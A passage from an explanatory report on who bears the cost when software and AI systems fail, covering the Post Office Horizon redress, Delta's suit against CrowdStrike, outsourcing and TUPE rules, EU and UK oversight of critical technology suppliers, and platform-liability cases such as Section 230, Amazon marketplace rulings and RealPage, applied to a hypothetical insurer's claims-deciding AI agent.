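Taxpayers have paid for the redress. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) puts the total at about £1.666 billion for more than 13,300 claimants, an average of £125,000 each. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that by late October the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. The Post Office also spent £308 million on law firms over 11 years, according to figures a campaigner obtained and Computer Weekly published.

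Patterson told the committee in January 2026 that Fujitsu accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but had set no money aside and would decide on an amount after the inquiry's final report. In June, the committee again called for an interim payment "immediately" (Asian Trader, *Ministers must clear remaining claims in Horizon Shortfall Scheme*, 2026). In a letter published in July, a minister said the government was still seeking a substantial contribution, contingent on the inquiry's next report (summarised in Beyond the Vote, 2026).

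Byrne has suggested splitting the cost equally, which would make Fujitsu's share £900 million of the £1.8 billion the government has budgeted. That is 60 years of profit for Fujitsu's UK services company, which made £15 million last year, but about nine months of profit for the whole group. So the UK company can pay its share only if its parent chooses to fund it. The Post Office still needs Fujitsu to run the system and has extended the contract to March 2027, as Black Country Radio's *Post Office agrees fresh extension to scandal-hit Fujitsu Horizon deal* reports.

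### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the "single-digit millions", which is less than 2% of the losses Delta claimed.

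CrowdStrike could have caught this fault far more cheaply than its customers could. Its investigation found that the update relied on 21 pieces of input when the program supplied only 20, and that the company's automatic checks had failed to catch the mismatch. CrowdStrike then sent the update to customers without first trying it on a small group. Delta says it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway.

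The length of the disruption is harder to blame on CrowdStrike alone, because other big US airlines recovered sooner. CrowdStrike says Delta turned down its help, while Delta says the offer came too late. A court would need to examine how Delta had set up its systems and how quickly it repaired them, and Delta holds much of that evidence.

Delta sued in a Georgia state court. CrowdStrike argued that the economic loss rule limited Delta to claims under its contract, but in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of its fraud claim. She accepted that Delta had alleged breaches of duties that exist independently of the contract. The ruling did not decide whether Delta's claims are true. If Delta proves gross negligence, the liability cap may not protect CrowdStrike, because Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce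 such caps against gross negligence claims.

### Did these rules help the industry or protect bad software?

The best argument for limited liability is that software vendors sell the same product to customers with very different amounts at stake. Suppose a small vendor sells 5,000 licences a year at $1,000 each, and one customer a year suffers a loss as large as Mortenson's. Covering those losses in full would add $390 to the price of every licence. A contractor that bids for hospitals might think this a bargain, but a builder who uses the program to price garages would be paying for somebody else's insurance. Many cheap and useful programs might never have been sold if vendors had had to provide full cover.

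The software industry grew enormously under these rules, but computers also became much cheaper and the internet gave vendors millions of new customers, so the growth is only limited evidence that the rules helped. Nobody knows how much smaller the industry would have been if courts had enforced fewer liability caps.

On the other side, some evidence suggests that the market was leaving worthwhile testing undone. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the research institute RTI prepared for a US government agency, estimated that software errors cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year, and that users bore more than half of this. It also estimated that feasible improvements in testing could save $22.2 billion of the total. RTI extrapolated these figures from surveys in a few industries, and they don't show that stricter liability would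 have produced better testing.

The argument from growth is much stronger for faults nobody knew about than for faults the vendor had already found. A vendor cannot easily price an unknown bug, but it can tell its customers about a known one at very little cost. Timberline had its memo, health-record vendors had contracts that kept hospitals quiet, and Fujitsu's engineers knew that Horizon made mistakes. A rule that removed the cap only when a vendor concealed a known and serious fault would have left most of the industry's protection in place. Health Imaging's *JAMA* reports that Koppel also wanted to preserve vendors' reasons to innovate, and one remedy he and Kreda proposed was to make faults easier to disclose.

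### What changes when the software is an AI model

A court could tell that ICL's software was wrong by comparing its output with the correct population figure. Many AI errors have no such standard. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses 1% of 100,000 claims, and the clerks it replaced would have wrongly refused 2%. The agent has made 1,000 mistakes, half as many as the clerks would have made. That makes it much harder to call the agent defective than a program that miscounted 1,000 residents.

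English law has a partial answer. One of the St Albans judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, said that a contract to supply a program includes an unwritten promise that the program is reasonably capable of doing its intended job, unless the contract provides otherwise. A court could compare the agent with competent clerks or with rival products. But AI vendors' standard contracts do provide otherwise, since they disclaim accuracy, so a client would first have to persuade the court that the disclaimer was unreasonable. (The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, will treat software as a product but do not cover pure economic loss.)

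The idea of a known fault also needs adjusting for AI. Timberline's memo listed four conditions that together triggered the bug, and the company could write a fix. An AI provider may know that its model sometimes invents facts but not when it will do so next, and retraining the model to prevent one kind of error can introduce others. A client learns almost nothing from a general warning that the model makes mistakes. The useful equivalent of Timberline's memo would give measured error rates for particular tasks and any patterns the provider has noticed, such as a tendency to misread handwritten claims.

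The learned-intermediary argument is also weaker for vendors of AI agents. Hospitals kept their doctors when they bought electronic records, but the insurer bought its agent to replace most of its clerks. An integrator that advertises savings on staff can hardly claim that it expected a person to check every decision.

Evidence may be the biggest practical problem. Timberline's lead programmer could reproduce Mortenson's error message years later by following the steps in the memo. An AI model can give different answers to the same request, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone sues. The Washington court ruled more than six years after Mortenson's bid, while Anthropic has retired some models about a year after releasing them. Anthropic has promised to preserve its publicly released models, but a client would still need Anthropic's cooperation or a court order to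 test one. The client would also need its own record, begun before anything went wrong, of what the agent read, what it decided and which version made the decision.

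## What do outsourcing rules demand of a supplier that takes over a client's work?

Mortenson used a program it had bought to prepare its own bids, whereas a company that outsources pays a supplier to do the work. Outsourcing contracts require much more of suppliers than software licences do, and employment law and financial regulation add further duties. The insurer's claims agent looks more like outsourced work than like bidding software, because the integrator runs the agent and the agent decides the claims. Vendors still tend to sell such agents on software terms.

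### What outsourcing contracts promise

An outsourcing contract usually sets service levels, which are measurable targets for the supplier's work. The insurer might require a claims supplier to decide 95% of claims within five working days and to keep wrongful refusals below 1%. A supplier that misses a target owes a service credit, a deduction from its fee. The client doesn't have to prove a loss or go to court to get the credit, and it can usually end the contract after repeated misses.

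Credits rarely cover the damage. Suppose the contract limits them to 10% of the monthly fee. The integrator charges about $41,700 a month, so the insurer would receive roughly $25,000 for six months of wrongful refusals, less than 1% of its $3 million loss. The insurer also needs to check whether credits are its only remedy. If they are, it can't claim damages, which could otherwise reach $500,000 under the liability cap.

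Service levels do help when a supplier's AI gives wrong outputs and nobody can establish why. Travers Smith's *Outsourcing Spotlight Autumn 2023* (2023) advises clients to ask what remedy the supplier will offer in that case. A limit on wrongful refusals makes that question less important, because it measures only the result. But vendors seek exceptions for bad client data, and under those exceptions the cause matters again.

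Other terms include a transition plan, which sets out who must do what as the work moves and can tie payments to each stage. Audit rights let the client inspect the supplier's records. Exit terms oblige an outgoing supplier to keep working for a while, hand over its records and help its successor, usually for a fee. Step-in rights let the client, or someone it appoints, temporarily take over a failing service.

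Step-in rights are the hardest of these to use with AI. The client of an ordinary outsourcing company can send in managers to direct the supplier's staff. The integrator has no claims staff to direct, and the insurer's 20 remaining clerks can't do the work of 60. The insurer can't run the provider's model itself, and if the provider caused the trouble by withdrawing the model, there is no service to take over. The right is useful only if the insurer keeps a tested substitute or can find clerks quickly.

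### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

Indiana hired IBM under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate and run much of the processing of applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM* (Inside INdiana Business) reports that the state ended the contract in 2009, after three years and dozens of complaints. According to the business newspaper IBJ, the problems included excessive delays in meeting applicants and processing their applications. IBM blamed outside events, including the recession and the floods of 2008, but an appeals court said IBM had not used its opportunities to adjust the contract.

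The courts took a decade to settle who owed what. In 2012 a trial judge ruled for IBM and rejected Indiana's claim for $400 million. The state's lawyers objected that the judge had not treated "IBM's concededly bad performance" as a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending the contract (Law360, 2012). Indiana's supreme court sided with the state in 2016. It found that IBM had "consistently failed to meet" certain timelines (iTnews, *IBM facing $159m bill over botched govt project*).

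Another judge set the damages at $128 million in 2017. But the state owed IBM about $50 million for unpaid fees and equipment, according to *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017) by Barnes & Thornburg, the state's law firm. IBM therefore owed a net of about $78 million, or 6% of the contract's planned value. The supreme court upheld the award in June 2019, and that October it corrected the date from which the state owed IBM interest.

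The deadlines helped because they gave the supreme court definite terms to hold against IBM. Most of the award ($125 million) also counted as direct damages, so IBM could not dismiss it as indirect loss. But the award depended on a debatable comparison between the state's more expensive "Hybrid" system and the "Modernization" that IBM had promised. Case Clips (2019), the Indiana courts' digest of rulings, records a partial dissent which pointed out that the majority had accepted the two as "essentially the same". If the insurer replaced a failed agent with better software and ten more clerks, the integrator would likewise object that it was being asked to pay for an upgrade.

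The money went to the state, IBM's client, not to the people who had waited for benefits. And IBM could afford to pay, while the insurer's small integrator cannot.

### Do the workers move with the work?

European law also gives suppliers duties towards the client's staff. Under the EU's Acquired Rights Directive of 2001 and the UK's Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006, known as TUPE, employees can move automatically to the company that takes over their work. They keep their pay, other terms and length of service. If the new employer dismisses them because of the transfer, the dismissal is normally unfair. The United States has no general equivalent.

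The Directive applies when a business, or part of one, changes hands and keeps its identity. The UK went further in 2006 and added the "service provision change", which, as *McCarrick v Hunter*, a judgment published by Devereux Chambers, points out, has no equivalent in the Directive. It covers a client that outsources a service, changes its contractor or brings the service back in-house. Several conditions apply:

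- The new employer's activities must be fundamentally the same as the old one's.
- An organised group of employees must have had that work as its main purpose. The official advisory service Acas says that one employee can be enough.
- The client must stay the same.
- The work must be more than a short one-off task, and the contract must not be mainly for a supply of goods.

The ruling closest to AI is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Anglo Beef Processors UK v Longland & Anor* (2016). Longland, a contractor's employee, graded beef carcases by eye at an abattoir in Perth. In 2014 the abattoir's owner, Anglo Beef, ended the contract and switched to a camera system for the grading. The company argued that the machine had replaced most of his job. The original tribunal held that the activity was still classifying carcases, "whether manually or electronically", so Longland had become Anglo Beef's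 employee and Anglo Beef had unfairly dismissed him. The appeal tribunal upheld that decision.

HRreview applies this ruling to a hypothetical company that outsources its accounts department's work. According to the article, the new service might look fundamentally different at first but may not be.

However, two workers usually stood at the machine both before and after the change, and they still labelled and swabbed the carcases. The abattoir's licence required 25 manual gradings a day, and the machine missed 1 to 1.5% of carcases, so at about 300 carcases a day, a person still had to grade roughly one in ten. The appeal judge also distinguished an earlier case in which the amount of work had fallen significantly before the transfer, so a bigger reduction than Anglo Beef's might change the result.

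In *Service contracts, strategic sourcing and the wide reach of AI*, the law firm Ashurst expects TUPE to apply when AI delivers much the same service faster, but perhaps not when AI changes the nature of the service. It compares the second situation with a case about a care home whose residents moved into homes of their own. Staff who had stayed awake on night shifts now slept on the premises, and TUPE did not apply because the way the care worked had changed. Ashurst cites no ruling on AI itself, and no court or official guidance seems to have settled how TUPE's tests apply when a model replaces a whole team.

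### The insurer's 40 clerks

If the insurer were British, the answer would depend partly on who ran the agent and how many people the integrator employed.

| | Insurer runs the agent itself | Integrator runs it, with staff to review claims | Integrator runs it, with no claims staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does another company take over the work? | No | Yes | Probably |
| Are the activities fundamentally the same? | Not relevant | Probably | Uncertain |
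| Do clerks transfer? | No | Quite likely | Untested |

The insurer can therefore avoid TUPE by licensing the agent and running it with its own remaining staff, even if the agent does the same work. Splitting the work among several vendors might have a similar effect. Personnel Today's *No service provision change under TUPE* (2008) describes a case in which advisers on a legal helpline in Cornwall did not transfer because nobody could identify a new provider that had taken over their work. Using a foreign integrator would not necessarily avoid TUPE, since CMS's *Guide to TUPE* notes that the rules can apply when work moves abroad.

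The Directive alone would probably give the clerks less protection. In *Süzen*, a 1997 case about school cleaners, the EU's Court of Justice held that losing a contract to a competitor is not a transfer if the competitor takes over neither significant assets nor a major part of the workforce. An integrator that takes no clerks and no important assets could rely on that. The test is somewhat circular, because a supplier can avoid the duty to take on staff by not taking them on. The UK rules also create an odd incentive, because an integrator that employs a few people to check refusals looks more like Anglo Beef than one that checks nothing, and so is more likely to inherit the clerks.

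If the 40 clerks do transfer, the integrator would owe $2.4 million a year in wages on a contract that pays it $500,000. It would almost certainly make them redundant. Ashurst explains that the law allows this for an economic, technical or organisational reason that involves changes in the workforce, provided the employer follows a fair procedure. If notice and redundancy pay averaged $15,000 a clerk, the bill would be $600,000, more than half of the integrator's assets.

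An integrator that expects this will ask the insurer for an indemnity or a higher price, so the insurer pays roughly what it would have paid to dismiss the clerks itself. Ashurst advises companies to settle the question in the contract. It also warns suppliers that when a contract ends, they may have to pay for the redundancies if the next contractor uses AI and TUPE doesn't apply.

If the clerks transfer, they must be consulted, their employer has to justify dismissing them, and they may get a chance at one of the reviewing jobs. A transfer doesn't pay for retraining or months without work, which proposed levies aim to cover. TUPE works well when cleaners move from one contractor to another, because the new contractor still needs cleaners.

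### Can a bank outsource its responsibility?

Financial regulators let companies outsource work but not responsibility for it. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) repeats that regulated firms must still vet their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for failures. If an AI agent wrongly refuses claims, the regulator will look first at the insurer.

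Barilone (2026) argues in *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* that American companies that collect mortgage payments also remain responsible for their AI vendors' errors. But official US guidance is not keeping up with the technology. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

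The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, turns this principle into contract terms. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, a bank or insurer must have a contract with precise performance targets, audit rights, and an exit plan with a transition period. An EU insurer that let an AI agent decide claims would probably need all of these. Anthropic's standard terms let it end the contract on 30 days' notice, which would be hard to reconcile with the required exit plan and transition period.

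DORA puts this duty on the insurer, and no vendor has to sell on those terms. A large bank can insist on them, but a small insurer may have to go without the product. However, since every financial client must ask for the same terms, a vendor that wants their business has good reason to offer standard terms that comply. DORA doesn't set a minimum liability cap, so a compliant contract can still have a low one.

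### Suppliers that regulators oversee directly

DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee a supplier directly if they designate it as critical. In deciding this, they consider how much damage its failure would do, how important its clients are, how heavily the industry relies on it, and how easily clients could replace it. A designated supplier must pay annual fees, report to the supervisors and accept inspections.

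According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a supplier that ignores the supervisors' recommendations must explain why, and the supervisors can make its refusal public. As a last resort, they can require banks to suspend or end their contracts with it. The supplier then loses revenue, but each client has to pay for moving to another supplier, as it does when a provider withdraws a model. Designation may also weaken clients' bargaining position, because suppliers can argue that official inspections make some of the clients' own audits unnecessary.

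In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference in early December 2026 thought dedicated AI developers were likely to qualify in future. One of them, Marc Andries, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable.

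The UK's critical third parties regime is similar, except that the Treasury chooses the companies. The first four, designated from July 13, 2026, were the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). By early December it had designated cloud companies but no dedicated AI developer.

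The gap is narrower than it looks, because Google Cloud sells Google's own AI models, and Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services sell models from other companies. But UK oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating a cloud company doesn't automatically cover every model it sells. Both regimes aim to prevent disruption, but neither sets compensation for clients that suffer it.

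### Providers that send in their own engineers

AI providers used to leave most of the reorganising to clients, integrators and consultants. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places its engineers inside client organisations. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) reports that the venture had raised more than $4 billion from investors including TPG, Brookfield, Advent and Bain. The company began by buying Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 deployment staff, according to Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). Anthropic has its own $1.5 billion venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

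These businesses do more than install software. According to the announcement that Advent International published, the engineers will help clients find uses for AI and "redesign organizational infrastructure". The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as promising to "put our engineers inside their teams, with the resources to ship".

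Neither provider appears to have published the contracts its deployment business uses, so a client should not assume that those contracts include service levels, credits or step-in rights. OpenAI's general terms make customers responsible for what its agents do, and a client that hires OpenAI's engineers would need to find out whether those terms also govern the systems the engineers build.

The clients may not be in a strong position to ask. Axios notes that the investors can introduce the products to companies they own, especially midsized ones without the expertise to deploy AI themselves. An investor that owns part of both the venture and a client could insist on fair terms between them, but it could also press the client to buy from the venture when a rival would offer better terms.

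### Does a tool supplier run the client's process?

Providers can object that outsourcing duties don't suit them, because they supply a tool and the client runs the process. This objection is strong for a provider that only sells access to a model. The insurer pays it $100,000 a year for the same model that hospitals and video game studios use. If the provider promised that fewer than 1% of refusals would be wrong, it would be responsible for the insurer's policy wording and records and the integrator's instructions to the agent, none of which it controls. It also charges far less than an outsourcing company, which would need more than $2.4 million a year to supply 40 clerks at the old salary and could put far more of its fee at risk.

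The objection is much weaker for the integrator, which chooses the model, writes the agent's instructions and decides when to update them, while the insurer sees the resulting decisions. If refusals suddenly double, the integrator is the company that can find out why and change the agent. Service levels, audits and help with exit all suit that role, even if the contract calls the product software.

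A provider's deployment business falls between the two. Once its engineers have studied and redesigned the claims department, the provider can no longer claim not to know how the client uses the model. But designing a process is different from running it. Like an architect, the provider should be responsible for flaws in its design but not for changes the client makes later.

On that reasoning, the deployment business should be responsible for its design, its tests and its advice on staffing. If its engineers told the insurer that 20 clerks could review the refusals when the work needed 23, the business should bear part of the resulting losses. If they recommended 23 and the insurer kept 20 to save $180,000 a year, the insurer should bear the losses. The contract would need a written handover that records the recommended number of clerks, the test results and the date on which the insurer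 took control. If the engineers stay on and keep adjusting the agent, the insurer never takes control, and the deployment business should then accept the same service levels as the integrator.

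## What do online platforms show about responsibility for other firms' conduct?

A provider that only sells access to a model still influences how thousands of companies work, because it sets the model's default behaviour, bans some uses and can cut off a client's access. Online platforms have similar power over the people and businesses that use them. Amazon controls how other companies' goods reach its customers, and Uber's software assigns jobs to drivers and sets the pay for each one. Courts and legislatures disagree widely about when a company that sets the conditions for other people's work is responsible for the results.

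### Immunity for what users post

Platforms get their strongest protection from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which the US Congress passed in 1996. Under it, a website does not count as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta, as the magazine Reason explains. The usual justification is that no platform can check every post, and a platform liable for all of them would delete anything risky. But the victim of an anonymous post may have nobody to sue.

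According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a company claiming Section 230 immunity must show that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information comes from another "information content provider".

AI companies will struggle with the last condition. Anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its content provider, and a chatbot's user supplies only the question. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI companies here. The main counter-argument is that a model merely rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human writers also rearrange words they have come across and are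 still liable for defamation.

Early rulings suggest the same but settle little. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2026), compares two decisions from March 2026. In Bouck, the court refused Meta immunity because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of ads. In Suddeth, the court granted immunity because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified content. A company that loses immunity can still defend itself like any other defendant, and Meta later defeated the Bouck claims on the ground that federal securities law overrode them.

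Section 230 probably matters very little for the insurer's agent. A policyholder whose claim the agent refused would sue over the refusal, which is a business decision rather than a publication.

### When a marketplace counts as a seller

Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a company called Lenoge. The battery exploded and burned her severely. Lenoge never appeared in court, and Amazon argued that it merely ran an "online marketplace" where Lenoge was the seller, according to Justia's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC*. In 2020 the California Court of Appeal ruled that Amazon was strictly liable, meaning that Bolger did not have to prove Amazon had been careless.

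The court relied on the fact that Amazon had stored the product, shown Bolger the listing, taken her payment and shipped the product in its own packaging, as Proskauer's *Another Court Gets on Hover Board with Online Marketplace Liability* recounts. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because her claim concerned Amazon's part in distributing the battery, not the words in Lenoge's listing.

Another California court extended the rule to a hoverboard that Amazon had not shipped. Horvitz & Levy report that Justice Wiley defended the result as a way to minimise the social cost of accidents. This is close to Calabresi's reasoning about the least-cost avoider. Amazon can remove a dangerous product from sale, and it can pay when the seller has vanished.

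Most courts that had considered the question disagreed with California, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Are Online Marketplaces Liable for Product Defects*. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party sold through Amazon. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote, much as it had done with Bolger's battery. The Supreme Court of Texas nonetheless held that Amazon was not the seller, because it had never owned the remote. That test is easy to apply, but a marketplace can easily avoid being classed as a seller by doing everything a shop does except taking ownership.

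Goldman, in *Amazon Is Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items*, predicted the "inevitable demise of online marketplaces". Amazon's marketplace has survived, but that is weak evidence against the prediction because most states side with Amazon on liability. In 2021 the company began paying many customers' injury and damage claims of up to $1,000 itself, and it tightened its rule that larger sellers carry liability insurance.

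The closest AI equivalent to Amazon is a cloud company that lists an integrator's agent, runs it and bills the client. A provider whose model the agent uses is more like a component maker. Neither comparison would help the insurer recover its $3 million, because these cases are about physical injury and the insurer's loss is purely financial.

### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and that it used this information to help them all charge more. ProPublica reports that one landlord told RealPage it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty homes.

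Landlords could reject RealPage's rent recommendations, so RealPage did not control them as an employer controls its staff. The government's case rested on RealPage's influence over many competing landlords at once. A landlord who raises rents alone risks losing tenants to the building next door. That risk shrinks if the landlord next door also uses the software, which is trained on both landlords' private data.

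RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a judge later approved the deal. It changes how the product works:

- RealPage may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not calculate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, as National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* explains.
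- The software may accept recommended rents automatically only if the user has switched that feature on, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*.
- A monitor can inspect the company's code and its records of how it trained the models, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*.

RealPage paid no damages in this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to help the government's case against landlords. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project called the deal a "sham" in Common Dreams, arguing that companies can fix prices with public data too. The settlement did not end separate lawsuits by states and tenants. In October 2025, more than two dozen of RealPage's property-company clients had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims, whereas the federal settlement required RealPage to change its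 software.

An integrator could get into similar trouble if it sold claims agents to ten competing insurers, pooled their private files and recommended how little each could offer a policyholder. Only the integrator would see the effect on the whole market. A provider is less exposed if it keeps its clients' data apart, as Anthropic does when it promises not to train models on customers' content. Ten insurers might still refuse the same valid claims because one model misreads a common clause. That would also harm policyholders, but it would be hard to call a conspiracy without shared data or an agreement.

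### Responsibility for workers a platform directs

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, responsibility depends on control. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs the people who work through it, the law presumes they are its employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge them and to have a human make any decision to suspend or fire someone.

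Platforms often classify workers as self-employed even when an app sets their pay and assigns their tasks. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the European Commission estimates one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status. These workers can miss out on the minimum wage and sick pay, and public budgets lose up to €4 billion a year in taxes and social insurance contributions.

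Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so on time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of it, while Germany and Denmark had not published drafts. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines, as it did when it fined Germany €34 million over a late whistleblower protection law. It is too early to know how the presumption will affect workers or prices.

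The directive would not make a provider the employer of the insurer's clerks, because the insurer directs their work. But two of its ideas could apply to AI vendors. One is that the facts matter more than the label in the contract. OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for what its agents do, for example, whoever actually shaped the agent's behaviour. (The US case *Mobley v. Workday*, over hiring software, raises the related question of whether a vendor can act as its client's agent.)

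The other idea is to put the burden of proof on the company that has the evidence. A rider cannot see how an app allocates jobs, and the insurer cannot see why the integrator's agent started refusing more claims. If the law presumed that a sudden rise in wrongful refusals came from the agent, the integrator would have to show that the insurer's records or instructions had caused it. The subpostmasters faced the opposite presumption, that the computer was right, and many could not rebut it.

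### How card networks moved fraud losses

Platforms can also reallocate costs without a court ruling. Until 2015, the bank that issued an American payment card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in a shop. The card networks wanted to replace magnetic stripes with chips, which are much harder to copy. Banks had to issue new cards and shops had to buy new terminals, and neither gained much unless the other also switched.

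From October 1, 2015, the networks made the shop pay if the customer's card had a chip but the shop had no terminal that could read it. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips, or if neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

Transactions with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% of in-person credit card and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa said the total dollar value of counterfeit fraud fell 49% between September 2015 and December 2018, PYMNTS reports. Hayashi's debit card figures cover a longer period and look worse for networks like Visa's.

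| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 |
| Networks that traditionally used a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 |

Hayashi suggests that criminals may have got around the chip by copying a card's data onto a fake card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled on the signature networks, which did not require a PIN. The networks had made shops pay for lacking chip terminals, but nobody had to pay for leaving out PINs, which were common in other countries.

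The new rule changed who bore the losses. By 2021, shops bore $7.90 of fraud per $10,000 on the signature networks and banks bore $4.30. Cardholders' losses rose to $2.50, although the rules that protect them had not changed. Without a comparable group of shops outside the scheme, these figures can't show how much fraud there would have been under the old rule.

This rule is attractive for AI contracts because who pays for a loss depends on whether each party took one visible precaution. The insurer and integrator could agree that the integrator must run a standard set of test claims every week and that the insurer must review one refusal in 20. The integrator would pay for wrongful refusals only if it skipped its tests and the insurer did its reviews. Otherwise, the insurer would pay. An arbitrator could decide from the records alone, without debating what adequate care means.

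But it is easier to check whether a shop has a chip terminal than whether a clerk has properly reviewed a refusal, since the clerk can approve it after a five-second glance. The agreed tests would also go out of date as the model changed, just as the chip rule became less effective once criminals adapted. The card networks could impose their rule because banks and shops both needed them. No company has that position between AI vendors and clients, though a large cloud company that sells many providers' models could write such a rule into its marketplace terms.

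### Notice before a platform changes its terms

The EU's platform-to-business regulation has applied since 2020 and protects companies that sell to consumers through online marketplaces, app stores and booking sites. A platform must give these companies at least 15 days' notice of changed terms, and more if they need longer to make technical or commercial adjustments. A change made without proper notice has no legal effect. A platform that wants to end its service to a business must normally give 30 days' notice and its reasons.

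BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes these rules as dormant for most of six years, until November 2025, when Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms. Booking.com changed its terms by the French regulator's deadline of January 31, 2026.

By then, the European Commission had already proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law. One objection, published in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, is that businesses would lose advance notice of termination and much of their ability to challenge a platform's decisions. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The regulation remains in force until the member states and Parliament agree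 on a repeal and that repeal takes effect.

The regulation would hardly help the insurer. It probably doesn't cover a provider that sells access to a model, because that provider isn't putting businesses in touch with consumers, although an app store inside a chatbot might qualify. Anthropic's terms also already give 30 days' notice of most changes, twice the European minimum. The requirement to give longer notice to businesses that need to adapt is more useful. If the insurer needs four months to retest its agent, a similar rule for AI would oblige the provider to consider that.

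### What a provider controls, and what it doesn't

The platforms in these cases had different kinds of control, and AI vendors have only some of them.

| Kind of control | Platform example | Provider | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets defaults | RealPage's automatic acceptance of rents | Yes, for the model in general | Yes, for how the agent handles claims |
| Sets rules of use and can suspend users | Amazon, Uber | Yes | Yes |
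| Monitors activity | Uber | Sees requests and answers, rarely what follows | Sees decisions, and sometimes complaints |
| Sets the pay for each job | Uber | No | No |
| Takes the end customer's payment | Amazon | No | Usually not |
| Pools competitors' private data | RealPage | Usually not | Possibly |

A provider's defaults can affect every client at once, as Anthropic's new filter on Claude Fable 5 did. Providers can also enforce their usage rules financially, for example by withdrawing cover for copyright claims from clients who break them.

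AI vendors know much less about what happens inside a client's business than about the traffic it sends them. A vendor that scans an insurer's traffic can see that an AI agent refused a claim for a damaged roof. It usually can't see whether the refusal was wrong, whether a clerk reviewed it or whether the policyholder dropped the claim.

So assigning responsibility for particular choices makes more sense than asking whether a provider "controls" its clients. The provider would be responsible if refusals rose because its update made the model interpret vague policy wording more strictly, and the insurer would be responsible if they rose because it instructed the agent to refuse every doubtful claim.

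### Would liability make providers look away?

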